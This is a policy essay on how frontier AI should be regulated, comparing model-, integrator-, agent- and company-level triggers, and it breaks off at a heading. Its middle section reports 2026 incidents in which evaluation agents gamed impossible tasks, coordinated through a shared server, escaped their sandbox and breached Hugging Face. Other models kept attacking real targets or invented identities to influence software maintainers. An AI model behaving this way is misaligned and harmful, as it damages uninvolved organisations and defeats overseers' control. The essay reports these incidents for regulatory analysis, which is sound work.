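Land was an integrator, someone who builds a system from models that others have trained. Poetiq, another integrator, scored 54.0 per cent on the same benchmark with a system that refines answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In his abstract, Land attributes that score to Gemini 3 Pro alone, although he credits Poetiq in his leaderboard table, so even a specialist can attribute a system's result to the model inside it.

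Regulating the developer instead of the model does not automatically solve this. A law that covers only companies that have trained a frontier model, as California's SB 53 does, excludes an integrator that has trained nothing, however broad the law's duties are. A trigger based on revenue or total spending could reach a large integrator, but it would reach one like Land, whose verified run cost a few thousand dollars, only if the threshold were so low that it also covered a huge number of harmless businesses.

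Integrators are common among the companies that sell agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some of these products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, come from the models' own developers, while others, such as Perplexity's Comet browser, come from other companies. Companies had published safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products. The rest had none, even where the model inside had been tested many times. Some companies may have tested their agents privately, since the index relied on public information and correspondence with them.

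A law could reach integrators indirectly by requiring model developers to watch for dangerous use and cut off the customers responsible. This has some promise because many products depend on three suppliers. In Land's system, OpenAI's servers handled most of the attempts, and the judges' prompts contained the rest. But the verified run used a service mode in which OpenAI retains no data, and a builder who wanted to avoid detection could split the work among suppliers so that none saw the whole task. Nobody can cut off a builder who has downloaded the weights of an open model, either.

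### Registering agents

Another option is to regulate the system or agent itself, regardless of who trained the models inside it. The EU already has separate rules for systems. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and regulate the network through which agents interact. Agents would trade with each other in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and a person would check outputs before they affected anything outside that market. This would limit the damage from unexpected group behaviour, but it would also rule out much of what people buy agents to do, such as browsing the open web, which Comet and similar products already do for their users.

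In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a registration scheme. She gives the example of an agent that receives $100,000 and instructions to make $1 million by selling goods online. It might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices without its user's involvement. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

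Companies already have to register with the state and name someone to receive legal papers, so a person with a claim against a company does not have to track down its shareholders. Under Hadfield's scheme, an agent would similarly have a public, traceable identity. If the law held the user or the model's developer liable, the registry would link the agent to that person or company. If legislators decided to let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the registry would record their assets too, and agents would need enough money or insurance to pay claims.

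Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. If an agent broke the law, the state could revoke its registration, and its trading partners would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". The rules would apply based on an agent's activity in the market, so they would cover an integrator's agent on the same terms as OpenAI's.

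Registration would identify who is responsible for an agent but would not establish whether the agent is dangerous. Hadfield presents it as infrastructure to which legislators could later add rules on training and conduct. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed a similar registry for frontier models, which would require developers to tell the government about their tests but not to meet any standard. She acknowledges that buyers of models might need a way to verify registration every time they send a request, and that this raises unsolved design questions.

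Legislators would also have to define an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no settled definition and wrote their own criteria, which include the ability to make at least three tool calls without help and to change things on a computer. Those criteria work for an index, but if registration were costly, a builder could avoid registering by making its product ask for approval after every second call.

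Counting agents would be just as awkward. Anthropic's research system typically creates three to five subagents at a time, and early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple query, so registering each one would be impractical. It would be manageable to register the whole product instead, but lawmakers would then have to decide when a new scaffold or a different model made it a new agent, much as the EU has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

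Enforcement is probably the most serious weakness in Hadfield's scheme, which relies on trading partners to check that an agent is registered. That works when an agent wants to buy stock or open an account. But an agent that breaks into a server, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, doesn't need the owner to accept its registration. An agent that a developer uses only for its own research may have no trading partner to check it.

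## The agent incidents of 2026 and risks that belong to the whole company

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to use a specified software flaw to break into a target program. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations and had no part in the exercise. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of them, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have covered the incident. It is harder to say whether a model-level rule that took effect earlier would have covered it.

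### The breach at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from an internal package server that many training and testing runs shared. They used that server to reach the internet and to leave one another messages.

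Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found the improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

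The trouble began with faulty tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for probing their surroundings, and that probing became more common during one training run.

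The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to generate correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. This account better explains why the agents kept going once they had the answers, though the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warn that it made mistakes.

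OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agent messages and forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
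| 5 July | The package server had failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, restricted access and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face and went public the next day |

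Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI learned of its part in this a week later, only because agents had by then attacked its own infrastructure too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

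On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It has since added a second, independent layer of network isolation for risky work and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, to training and evaluation. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for.

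In a later experiment that bears directly on the choice of unit, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions from its own products. The result is preliminary, but if it holds, a scaffold can change how a model behaves as much as what it can do, and a regulator who tested only the product version would have seen a fairly well-behaved model.

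### One outside tester, four developers

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The runs took place in an environment built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did have access.

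The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted in its written reasoning that publishing such software would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three models in three different situations are too few to establish a trend.

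In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In a later assessment, it put more weight on the models. It conceded that pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and described new tests, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no legitimate solution. The diagnosis matters for regulation because better model tests would do little about an open connection that nobody knew of, but might reveal a model that keeps attacking after recognising a real company.

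The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since tightened its rules for outside testers, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company is moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

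Irregular's environment had the same fault when it tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face breach. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular says no model escaped from a sandbox, and that the firm has since cut off internet access for every model it tests. Meta learned of its case from Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays CNBC's reporting and puts Irregular's staff at about 35.

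*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they made their disclosures one at a time, with Google last. Each developer could describe its own case, but only Irregular was in a position to count them all. On 7 August it would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

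Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the Irregular cases from another incident that summer, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet for a test. The model invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software, according to ComplexDiscovery. The institute found no resulting harm. The connection worked as the testers intended, so the main cause was the model's behaviour.

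### Sorting the causes

| Cause | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, coordinated and attacked an outside company | One model carried on although it knew its target was real, and another reasoned its doubts away | Models gained access to outside systems |
| Test set-up | Many tasks had no known solution | The instructions wrongly ruled out internet access | The same fault in Irregular's environment |
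| Security | Many runs shared one vulnerable server | Too little checking of routes to the internet | An open connection |
| Staffing | On-call staff let the run continue, and leaders lacked the full picture | Too few people on security, to judge by the later transfer of engineers | Reliance on a small outside firm |
| Reporting | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | About three months passed before discovery | Meta learned from Irregular, and Google disclosed last |

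Four of the five rows concern how organisations behave, but the number of rows doesn't show how much model behaviour contributed. Asking which change would have prevented each incident is more useful. In the Irregular cases, closing the connection would probably have been enough, since the models used an open route. At OpenAI, staff had already repaired the server once, and the agents found another way through it almost immediately. Better security and a model that gave up on an impossible task would each have helped, but neither looks sufficient alone.

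### Risks that no single model accounts for

The incidents all involved models doing something harmful, but some of the risks Ball and Ramakrishnan list do not begin with a model's behaviour.

One company-wide risk is the theft of an algorithmic secret, such as a training method that makes models far more capable. If Pellworth guards such a method badly, a foreign rival could steal it and build a dangerous model, however safe P-1 is. Legislators would struggle to specify in advance which secrets to regulate, and a precise description might give away valuable information.

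Another risk is sabotage by insiders. An employee whom Pellworth failed to vet might damage the systems that keep its models under control. A better-placed employee might corrupt the company's checks for worrying behaviour, and Pellworth could then submit a reassuring test report on P-1 in good faith.

A developer might also quietly remove an internal safeguard. None of the 2026 incidents fits this description exactly, but in a related case, a control was missing from one part of a company while it worked elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. An inspection of the public product would not have found the gap. Anthropic disclosed it in its August Risk Report, which suggests that a regular report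 on the whole company can reveal such gaps, at least when the company is willing to include them.

Developers also use unreleased models for their own research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that the same Risk Report disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web adds that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's most capable models now do much of its research and engineering work, and that Anthropic believes this has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

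The last risk on the list is that one flawed model affects the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a misaligned model to create new models, update old ones or monitor the company's security. The Hugging Face investigation came close to this problem. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. They also did not examine whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data, because that was outside the agreed scope.

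Models can also affect one another through what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Tests of that model on a clean machine would not have included those materials. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar example of two models that are each fairly safe alone but could be dangerous if the company doesn't keep them apart. One is a capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other has that knowledge but can do little with it.

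### How far a model-level rule could stretch

Defenders of model-level rules have a good answer to much of this. Legislators could keep regulating by model but make the duties apply earlier. A rule could require Pellworth to show that it can contain P-1 before it lets the model use any tools, whether for customers, for its own staff or for a test. Such a rule would have covered the research model at OpenAI and all the models in Irregular's environment, provided they met the threshold. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of a gap in coverage than of a mistake in regulating by model.

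It would have to start very early, though. SB 1047 covered internal use, but it did not require a risk assessment for training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, so only the bill's pre-training duties could have applied to them. Rules that require capability tests also create more chances for this kind of accident, since developers and their contractors run the most revealing tests with safeguards off. A law that requires developers to test a dangerous model should therefore also require them to contain it during the test.

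The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the model's life cycle, but a model that never goes on the market may fall outside the AI Act. At OpenAI, a regulator would have a stronger legal basis for acting on GPT-5.6 Sol than on the research model, although Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It would be odd if the duty to report an attack by 700 agents depended on the few that ran on a commercial product.

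Earlier reporting deadlines would not have helped much either. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed its model's involvement within about a day of discovering it. Anthropic published its incidents six days after identifying them, but the April incident had gone unnoticed for far longer. A deadline that starts when a company finds out gives it no reason to monitor carefully or search old records. Legislators would need to require the monitoring as well, and they could attach that duty to each covered model.

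Extending a model-based rule is harder when the weakness is in something that models share. The signals at OpenAI came from training runs in May, an evaluation in June and a server failure in July. If the company had kept a separate safety file for each model, each file might have held one odd event, and somebody would still have had to read the files together. A rule could require each file to describe the shared server, the response team and the other models on the network. But most of the required content would then concern the company, and Pellworth would repeat the same account of its security in every model's report.

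Stolen training methods and abolished committees are even harder to address through rules aimed at models, because the harm can begin without a model behaving badly or even existing. These risks support placing duties on the company, but they are much weaker evidence about what should trigger those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are large enough that either a compute threshold or a spending threshold would probably cover them. Someone who accepts every risk on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list could still prefer a hybrid rule.

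Company-wide duties also need to be specific. OpenAI already had an incident response plan and an internal group of safety leaders when its on-call team let the June evaluation continue. A law that only required such a plan would have changed nothing that day. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is more useful because it specifies what staff should do when they are unsure.

### The tester that develops no models

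A rule aimed only at developers has the opposite weakness. It leaves out Irregular, which trains no frontier models. Irregular announced a funding round in September 2025 that ComplexDiscovery puts at $80 million, so the hypothetical audit rule, with its $1 billion spending threshold, would not apply to it. Yet one fault in Irregular's environment affected four developers. A rule for companies would also leave out the UK institute, which is a public body.

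Developers could be responsible for the testers they hire. Anthropic has more or less accepted this. It says it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible and will check its suppliers more rigorously. Making developers responsible gives the firm with the most money and expertise a reason to inspect the test environment. But four developers might each make the same inspection and miss the same fault, and none would have the right to know what happened to the others. It is also unclear who owes what to the organisations whose systems the models entered. ImmuniWeb, a security company, notes that a California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but leaves open whether the tester, the developer or both bear the main duty.

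Legislators could instead attach duties to an activity, so that anyone who runs a frontier model with its safeguards off has to verify that it is isolated and monitor the run. This would cover Irregular, the UK institute and the developers on the same terms. The burden would fall partly on independent testing, which is already scarce. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings. If outside testing became slow or legally risky, developers would do more of the testing alone. Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered whether a harsh report of their own might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

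A duty to report would be less demanding than a full set of security rules. Irregular, a firm of about 35 people, could have met a requirement to notify a regulator and every affected organisation once it knew of the fault. Someone outside the firm would then have known the number of cases by August.

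## The Carnegie proposal to regulate large developers

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should impose company-wide duties on the few firms that spend the most on developing general-purpose AI. Ball, a policy analyst, co-wrote the paper before taking a job at the White House, where he was working when it came out. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

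Their proposal aims to prevent severe harm from the most advanced systems, which they think five to ten American firms produce. It excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces.

### Two arguments in one proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend two claims, one about which companies the law should cover and one about what those companies should have to do. The argument about coverage has seven steps:

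1. Frontier AI may soon pose severe risks of new kinds, and experts disagree about how large these are and how to measure them.
2. The law should therefore act before serious harm occurs, and one of its main tasks is to produce evidence about the risks.
3. For that it needs a trigger that identifies the companies at the frontier and keeps working as the technology changes.
4. Properties of models make poor triggers. Training compute is an increasingly bad guide to capability, and a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.
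5. Uses also make poor triggers, because there are too many to foresee and many dangers arise during training, where users can't detect them.
6. The leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do.
7. So the law should cover a company because of the company's own characteristics, such as its spending.

The argument about duties is shorter:

1. Some serious risks come from a company's security, staff or internal arrangements, or from the way its models interact.
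2. Requirements about the properties of particular models can't deal with those risks.
3. So the duties should concern the developer's activities as a whole, and any requirements about models should form part of that.

Neither conclusion depends on the other.

Ball (2025) had made a shorter version of the case in April, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that developers already changed their models' weights almost weekly, and that researchers were working on models that would learn continuously. A regulator assessing a model might therefore find that it had changed before the assessment was over, while the company that developed it would still be there.

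### How the billion-dollar trigger would work

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer what they call illustrative wording for a statute. It defines the relevant research as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the aim of making them capable of "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at a level comparable to or above typical human thinking. A company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent "more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on that research, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

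Pellworth spent $3 billion last year, so the law would cover it from 1 January, before it had decided what to train next. A rival that spent $700 million last year but has budgeted $1.4 billion for this year would also be covered from January. A third firm that budgeted $900 million but decided in August to spend $1.2 billion would be covered from August. The clause about plans matters because a trigger based only on last year's accounts would cover a fast-growing company a year late.

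The sample wording has gaps. It counts spending on developing or training models, so a firm that spent $2 billion building agents on top of P-1, without training anything, could argue that none of its spending counted. A firm that spent the same amount on a model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the law too, because it isn't aiming at a wide range of tasks. This would exclude the small, specialised models that worried California's governor when he vetoed SB 1047.

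Legislators could change the dollar figure or count only spending on computing. They could also combine conditions. A law that covered any company that spends $1 billion a year or has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would include the start-up that trains one large model on $200 million of rented computing. A law that required both conditions would cover Pellworth but not the start-up.

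Someone also has to check the figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws the lesson from an earlier AI rule in New York that when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, a great many may decide that it doesn't. Spending has an advantage here because research spending is tax-deductible. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ball in September 2025, gives Ball's view that companies therefore track it accurately and tend to overstate it. A company that hid research costs from the AI regulator would have to give up the deduction or report different figures to the tax authorities. But the tax category includes all kinds of research, so Pellworth would still have to separate its spending on general-purpose models from its spending on, say, chip cooling, and it would have a reason to overstate the amount spent on chip cooling.

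### Why they reject rules about uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. They count at least a dozen states with bills built on the same framework. As they describe it, HB 1709 would have applied to companies, except small businesses, that developed, distributed or used AI. Those companies would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services and opportunities such as loans, healthcare or jobs.

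The problem was that the bill's definition of a decision included small choices made on the way to a larger one. For example, an employer who advertises a job on social media might need an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer who asks a chatbot to help write the job description might need one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, which is inconsistent with their statement that the bill exempted small businesses, but the example works for a larger employer.

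They expect such rules to slow the adoption of AI. Companies would move decisions about AI to senior management, whereas new general-purpose technologies tend to spread best when many people experiment with them. Users would also have to answer technical questions about the models that even AI researchers find hard.

HB 1709 is a weak test case, though. The bill was about discrimination, and its faults came largely from one very broad definition. A narrow rule about uses, such as one for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, wouldn't necessarily have the same faults. The proposal's better argument is that some frontier risks can't be dealt with at the point of use. If a model has learned in training to deceive or blackmail people, its user is a potential victim, and it makes little sense to hold the user responsible for preventing the harm.

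Ball argues in his earlier paper that if agents built on one model commit 10,000 frauds in a day, a purely use-based system leaves the police to pursue each fraud, while the developer may have no duty to act. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, he mocked the idea of suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic and said that an AI company has some responsibility for reducing well-known dangers.

Neither author wants to abolish rules about uses. They want them to do less of the work at the frontier.

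### Disclosure without defining a new model

A model-level disclosure rule applies when a developer releases a new model, so it must define "new model." Counting every small change to the weights would mean constant paperwork for developers, while counting only large training runs would miss a new scaffold or a combination of old models. The EU has tried to draw this line with its one-third criterion and its rule for original providers, but both produce strange results.

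Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest two duties that avoid the question. A covered developer would report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and on the tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

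Suppose Pellworth reports in March and gives P-1 a much better scaffold in May. The regulator asks whether Pellworth expected a substantial gain in capability, and nobody has to decide whether the result is still P-1. If Pellworth did expect such a gain, it should have disclosed the decision in May. Otherwise, the change appears in the next regular report. The same test would apply if Pellworth had started a new kind of training or given a model to its own researchers.

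The Carnegie proposal treats model specs the same way. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Each publicly available model or system would need an up-to-date spec, but the developer could write one spec for all its products or a separate one for each.

The proposal still requires drawing lines. Pellworth's lawyers have to argue about what counts as "substantial" or "major". These terms are vaguer than a count of operations, but they focus the argument on how much more dangerous the system has become, which is what the regulator wants to know. A duty to report discoveries also rewards a company for discovering little. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this complaint about capability-based triggers, and it applies in a milder form to their own disclosure duty. Requiring the company to list its tests helps, because a short list looks bad.

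The two disclosure duties produce these benefits, although the Carnegie proposal attributes them to regulating by company. If a compute threshold brought Pellworth under the law once, the same duties could apply from then on, and nobody would need to define a new model again. Anthropic's Risk Reports already follow a regular schedule without a spending threshold.

### From transparency to nuclear-style supervision

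The proposal leaves open how demanding the duties should be. A light law would only require covered developers to disclose practices such as how they test for danger, watch for insider threats and monitor risky internal deployments. A stricter law would make them adopt plans for managing risk. It might also require internal measures to make the plans work, such as a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

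The strictest option is supervision like that of American nuclear plants. Each plant needs an operating licence for its particular site, inspectors are there continuously, and staff need security clearance and long formal training. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this possibility without endorsing it. They consider some transparency requirements justified but say they may disagree with each other about going further.

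They disagree about whether regulation should replace ordinary liability for accidents or make use of it, and they refer readers to their separate papers for these views. In his paper, Ball proposes that government license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined and met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The scheme has no threshold because developers bring themselves under the rules by applying.

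Ball prefers private bodies because he expects a central regulator to be underfunded and slow to adopt technology. He also thinks professions threatened by AI would lobby it to hold AI back. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's overall vision but sees limits to the scheme for transformative AI and where governments treat AI as a matter of national security.

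Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as an intermediate step, a hybrid that would apply company-wide duties to any developer that had trained one model with 10^26 operations or spent $100 million on the computing for one. According to Wiblin, Ball opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53, even though the trigger for SB 53's stricter duties depends partly on models.

### Splitting the company

Pellworth could try to escape a billion-dollar trigger by dividing its research among four subsidiaries that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already have ways to handle this kind of evasion. Courts can sometimes pierce the corporate veil, which means holding owners responsible for a company's obligations. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat businesses that operate together as one employer, and banking law has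 tests for who controls a company. They add that an attempt like Pellworth's would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

This seems right for subsidiaries. Drafters can make it easier still by having the law count the combined spending of all affiliates, as SB 53 does with revenue, so that nobody has to wait for a court to look behind the corporate structure.

The spending threshold works less well for independent companies that share research. Suppose two firms, neither of which controls the other, spend $600 million each and share everything they learn. Together they run a $1.2 billion research programme, but neither reaches the threshold. The timing of spending creates another loophole. If a firm buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses them for five years, it has spent either $1.5 billion in one year or $300 million in each of five, depending on the accounting. The sample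 wording uses "spent" without specifying which method applies. Tax and competition lawyers routinely solve similar drafting problems.

### DeepSeek and the firms that spend less

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks before the Carnegie paper, raises a difficult objection to this approach. It finds that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable" because they can cover companies from other industries that only dabble in AI and miss small but influential firms such as DeepSeek. It also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount.

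The warning concerns "customary" measures that take no account of the AI industry, and spending on general-purpose AI research isn't such a measure. A supermarket chain with $40 billion in sales and a $50 million AI team would be far below the threshold, because its other spending doesn't count. The part of the objection about companies that only dabble in AI therefore doesn't apply to the Carnegie trigger.

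The part about DeepSeek is harder to answer. The company estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, based on the hours its chips ran and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. People often quote this figure as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI, but it leaves out earlier research and experiments.

The Carnegie trigger counts a year's research spending, including salaries, failed experiments and unsuccessful training runs. To cross it, DeepSeek would have to spend $1 billion in a year, nearly 180 times the $5.6 million training figure for V3. It might spend far more than $5.6 million and still be well short of $1 billion. Because DeepSeek is a private company that doesn't publish its research budget, the training figure isn't enough to determine whether it crosses the trigger.

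A compute threshold would do no better, because at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5.6 million buys roughly 8 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. The table compares three triggers for invented firms, including one that resembles the popular picture of DeepSeek.

| Firm | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion a year | A model above 10^26 operations |
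|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain: $40 billion in sales, $50 million on AI | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up: no sales, one model trained on $200 million of computing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient lab: few sales, $300 million a year on research, a strong model from a $6 million run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only a trigger based on what a model can do, or on how many people use it, would reliably identify an efficient lab that the spending trigger misses. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan say they would consider a rule for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, though they want legislators to be cautious about it while experts still disagree on the evidence. Such a rule could supplement the spending trigger. It would apply too late to govern the model's training, but it would give the regulator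 some authority over the lab.

DeepSeek is also Chinese. An American regulator might identify it perfectly and still be unable to inspect its offices or question its staff.

### When dangerous capability spreads

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that models well behind the frontier become dangerous, so that many people could use one to help make a biological weapon. They concede that regulating the biggest firms would then not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. A second company-based regime might cover the smaller firms with such models if there were few enough to manage, but they don't expect the number to stay manageable. Strict controls on who may own or run a model would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without close cooperation between countries. They would put money into making society harder to attack, partly with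 the help of frontier models.

They argue that the leading firms should remain regulated because new dangers will still appear there first. In his earlier paper, Ball says this gives the state a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do.

He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. If that held for the whole cost of developing it, a capability that took $1 billion of research would take $100 million a year later and $10 million the year after that. This calculation is crude, because the cost of running a model can fall faster than the cost of inventing one. But later developers can avoid many of the first developer's mistakes, so the billion-dollar threshold may protect the public from a particular capability for only a year or two.

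A newer case supports the same conclusion. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that even sceptics rated it roughly equal to the best public models from early that year. The White House said Moonshot achieved this partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If so, Anthropic's spending helped make K3 possible, and that spending would not appear in Moonshot's accounts.

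The case also offers an argument for company-wide duties. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look remarkable until someone compares the accounts. Stout argues that the company selling access is best placed to make that comparison because it sees the payments and the patterns of queries. He expects better security at the laboratories to come faster than legislation. If legislators did require it, the duty would concern how a company monitors its customers, and testing Fable's capabilities would not be a substitute.

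### Models that outlive their maker's control

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Suppose Pellworth releases P-1 the same way and goes bankrupt a year later. The regulator would no longer have a developer to regulate, even though P-1 would still be running on thousands of other people's machines.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't deal separately with open-weight models, which are a problem for their proposal because continuous supervision is one of the main attractions of regulating a company. Pellworth can update, monitor or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it can do none of this once the weights are public. In a note to his earlier paper, Ball accepts that developers of open models often can't monitor use and that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. At the time, he thought the benefits of such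 models probably outweighed the added risk, and he called the solution unclear.

Model-level rules have much the same difficulty. Company-wide duties can still cover the decision to publish. Under the disclosure scheme, releasing P-1's weights would surely count as a major decision if P-1 were dangerous, and Pellworth would have to explain it. After the release, other measures would have to provide protection.

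Ball told Wiblin that the government can't reliably stop someone from making an open model for a bioweapon without massive intrusion into private life. He wants several imperfect barriers instead, including checks by the companies that make DNA to order. If those companies screen every order above 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), a customer can still get around the checks by ordering pieces of 49 from different suppliers and joining them. Disease surveillance then has to catch what the screening misses.

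He seems to have become more critical of open models since then. In the same interview, he said he had entered the field partly to defend them, because they might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, though he conceded that they might turn out to be terrible. By July 2026, as Stout quotes him, he was calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment at the frontier. Stout disagrees and points to Linux, a free operating system that large businesses have been built on.

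### Does it protect the incumbents?

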